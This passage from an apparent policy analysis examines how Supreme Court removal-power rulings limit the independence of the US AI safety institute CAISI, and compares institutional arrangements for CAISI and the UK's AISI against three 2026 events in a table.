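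- The governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, keep their protection. The Court upheld it the same day in *Trump v. Cook*, citing the bank's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as narrow, because it turned on the administration's failure to let the governor argue her case.
- The Court did not decide whether Congress may protect judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court.
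- An office that exercises no executive power may fall outside the rule, but the Court did not define where executive power ends.
- The Court did not settle the position of "inferior officers", who work under a superior such as a department head. Two older decisions let Congress limit their removal in some cases.

CAISI's director could argue that each of the last two exceptions applies, because the Commerce Secretary chooses the director, and CAISI makes no binding rules, decides no legal cases and takes nobody to court. Congress could therefore try to protect the director from removal. But the Court also held that the president must be able to remove anyone under his "general administrative control", and it is hard to see how a unit of the Commerce Department would fall outside that description. Even if the protection survived, a president might claim the right to dismiss the director without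 going through the secretary.

The ruling also makes it harder for Congress to give CAISI both power and independence. If CAISI only runs voluntary tests, its director has some chance of lawful protection from removal. That chance would shrink if CAISI licensed auditors, as the Great American AI Act proposes, because it would more clearly be exercising executive power. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, suggested that Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers if it had known that presidents would control them. Members may now hesitate to create a strong AI regulator for the same reason.

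In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor asked why only the agency that sets monetary policy should be exempt. Cass Sunstein, a law professor, also sees a good case in principle for an independent AI commission. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, he wrote that it is unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress could still create one. He suggested that a president could publicly promise to dismiss its members only for cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, but breaking it would hurt the president politically.

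According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can still protect an agency's procedures. It can require Senate confirmation of the agency's leaders, a minimum number of members for any decision, or a vote large enough to need support from both parties. These rules can leave an agency unable to act when seats are empty, which would be a serious problem for testers who may have only days with a model. A legal deadline for publishing results seems a better choice for CAISI because it limits what officials may do with a report without restricting the president's power to dismiss officials.

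### Three events from 2026

The table shows how each arrangement would have affected the reported June order that CAISI stop publishing, the replacement of Collin Burns in April, and the abolition of DSIT in July. It assumes that the anonymous accounts of the American events are correct and that each arrangement was already in place without the others. "Exposed" means that the event would still have happened, but the public would have learned more about who was responsible or why.

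No arrangement for AISI could have stopped the Prime Minister from abolishing DSIT, so that column shows whether AISI would still have had to change hosts. Two rows concern only the United States, where the president cannot abolish the Commerce Department without Congress. The entries are judgements about how officials would probably have behaved.

| Arrangement | Order to stop publishing | Removal of a director | Abolition of the host | Cost in speed or access |
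|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework document with published instructions | Exposed | Exposed | No effect; the new host would have to reissue it | Very little |
| Fixed term, with dismissal only for cause | No effect | Delayed, if the term began on announcement and the courts allowed it | No effect | Slower to replace a weak director |
| Legal duty to publish by a deadline | Prevented a general halt, but not delays to sensitive reports | No effect | No effect | Companies may share less |
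| Multi-year budget line | No effect | No effect | No effect on the move; would expose a later cut | Slower to add or move money |
| Right of access to the head of government | No effect, as the order came from the White House | No effect | No effect | Very little |
| Conflict-of-interest register | No effect | Exposed, by showing whether Burns could have avoided conflicts | No effect | Fewer staff free to test some models |
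| Outside scientific board | Exposed | Exposed | No effect | Time for reviews and security clearance |
| Service agreements | No effect | No effect | No effect on the move, but less disruption | Very little |
| EU-style legal powers inside a department | No effect | No effect | No effect on the move, but the work would have to continue | Stronger access after release; companies may volunteer less before it |
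| Technical institute or university as host | Delayed, unless the contract gave officials control | Delayed, as the institute would employ the director | Prevented | Harder to reach ministers and secret material |
| Statutory body on the British model | Prevented, if its act gave it control of publication | Delayed | Prevented; only the sponsoring department would change | About two years to set up, and less everyday contact with ministers |
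| CAISI written into law but kept in Commerce | No effect without a duty to publish | No effect | Congress would already have to agree | Very little |
| Separate US agency | Delayed | Probably no effect after *Trump v. Slaughter* | Congress would already have to agree | New support services, and possible loss of access to classified tests |
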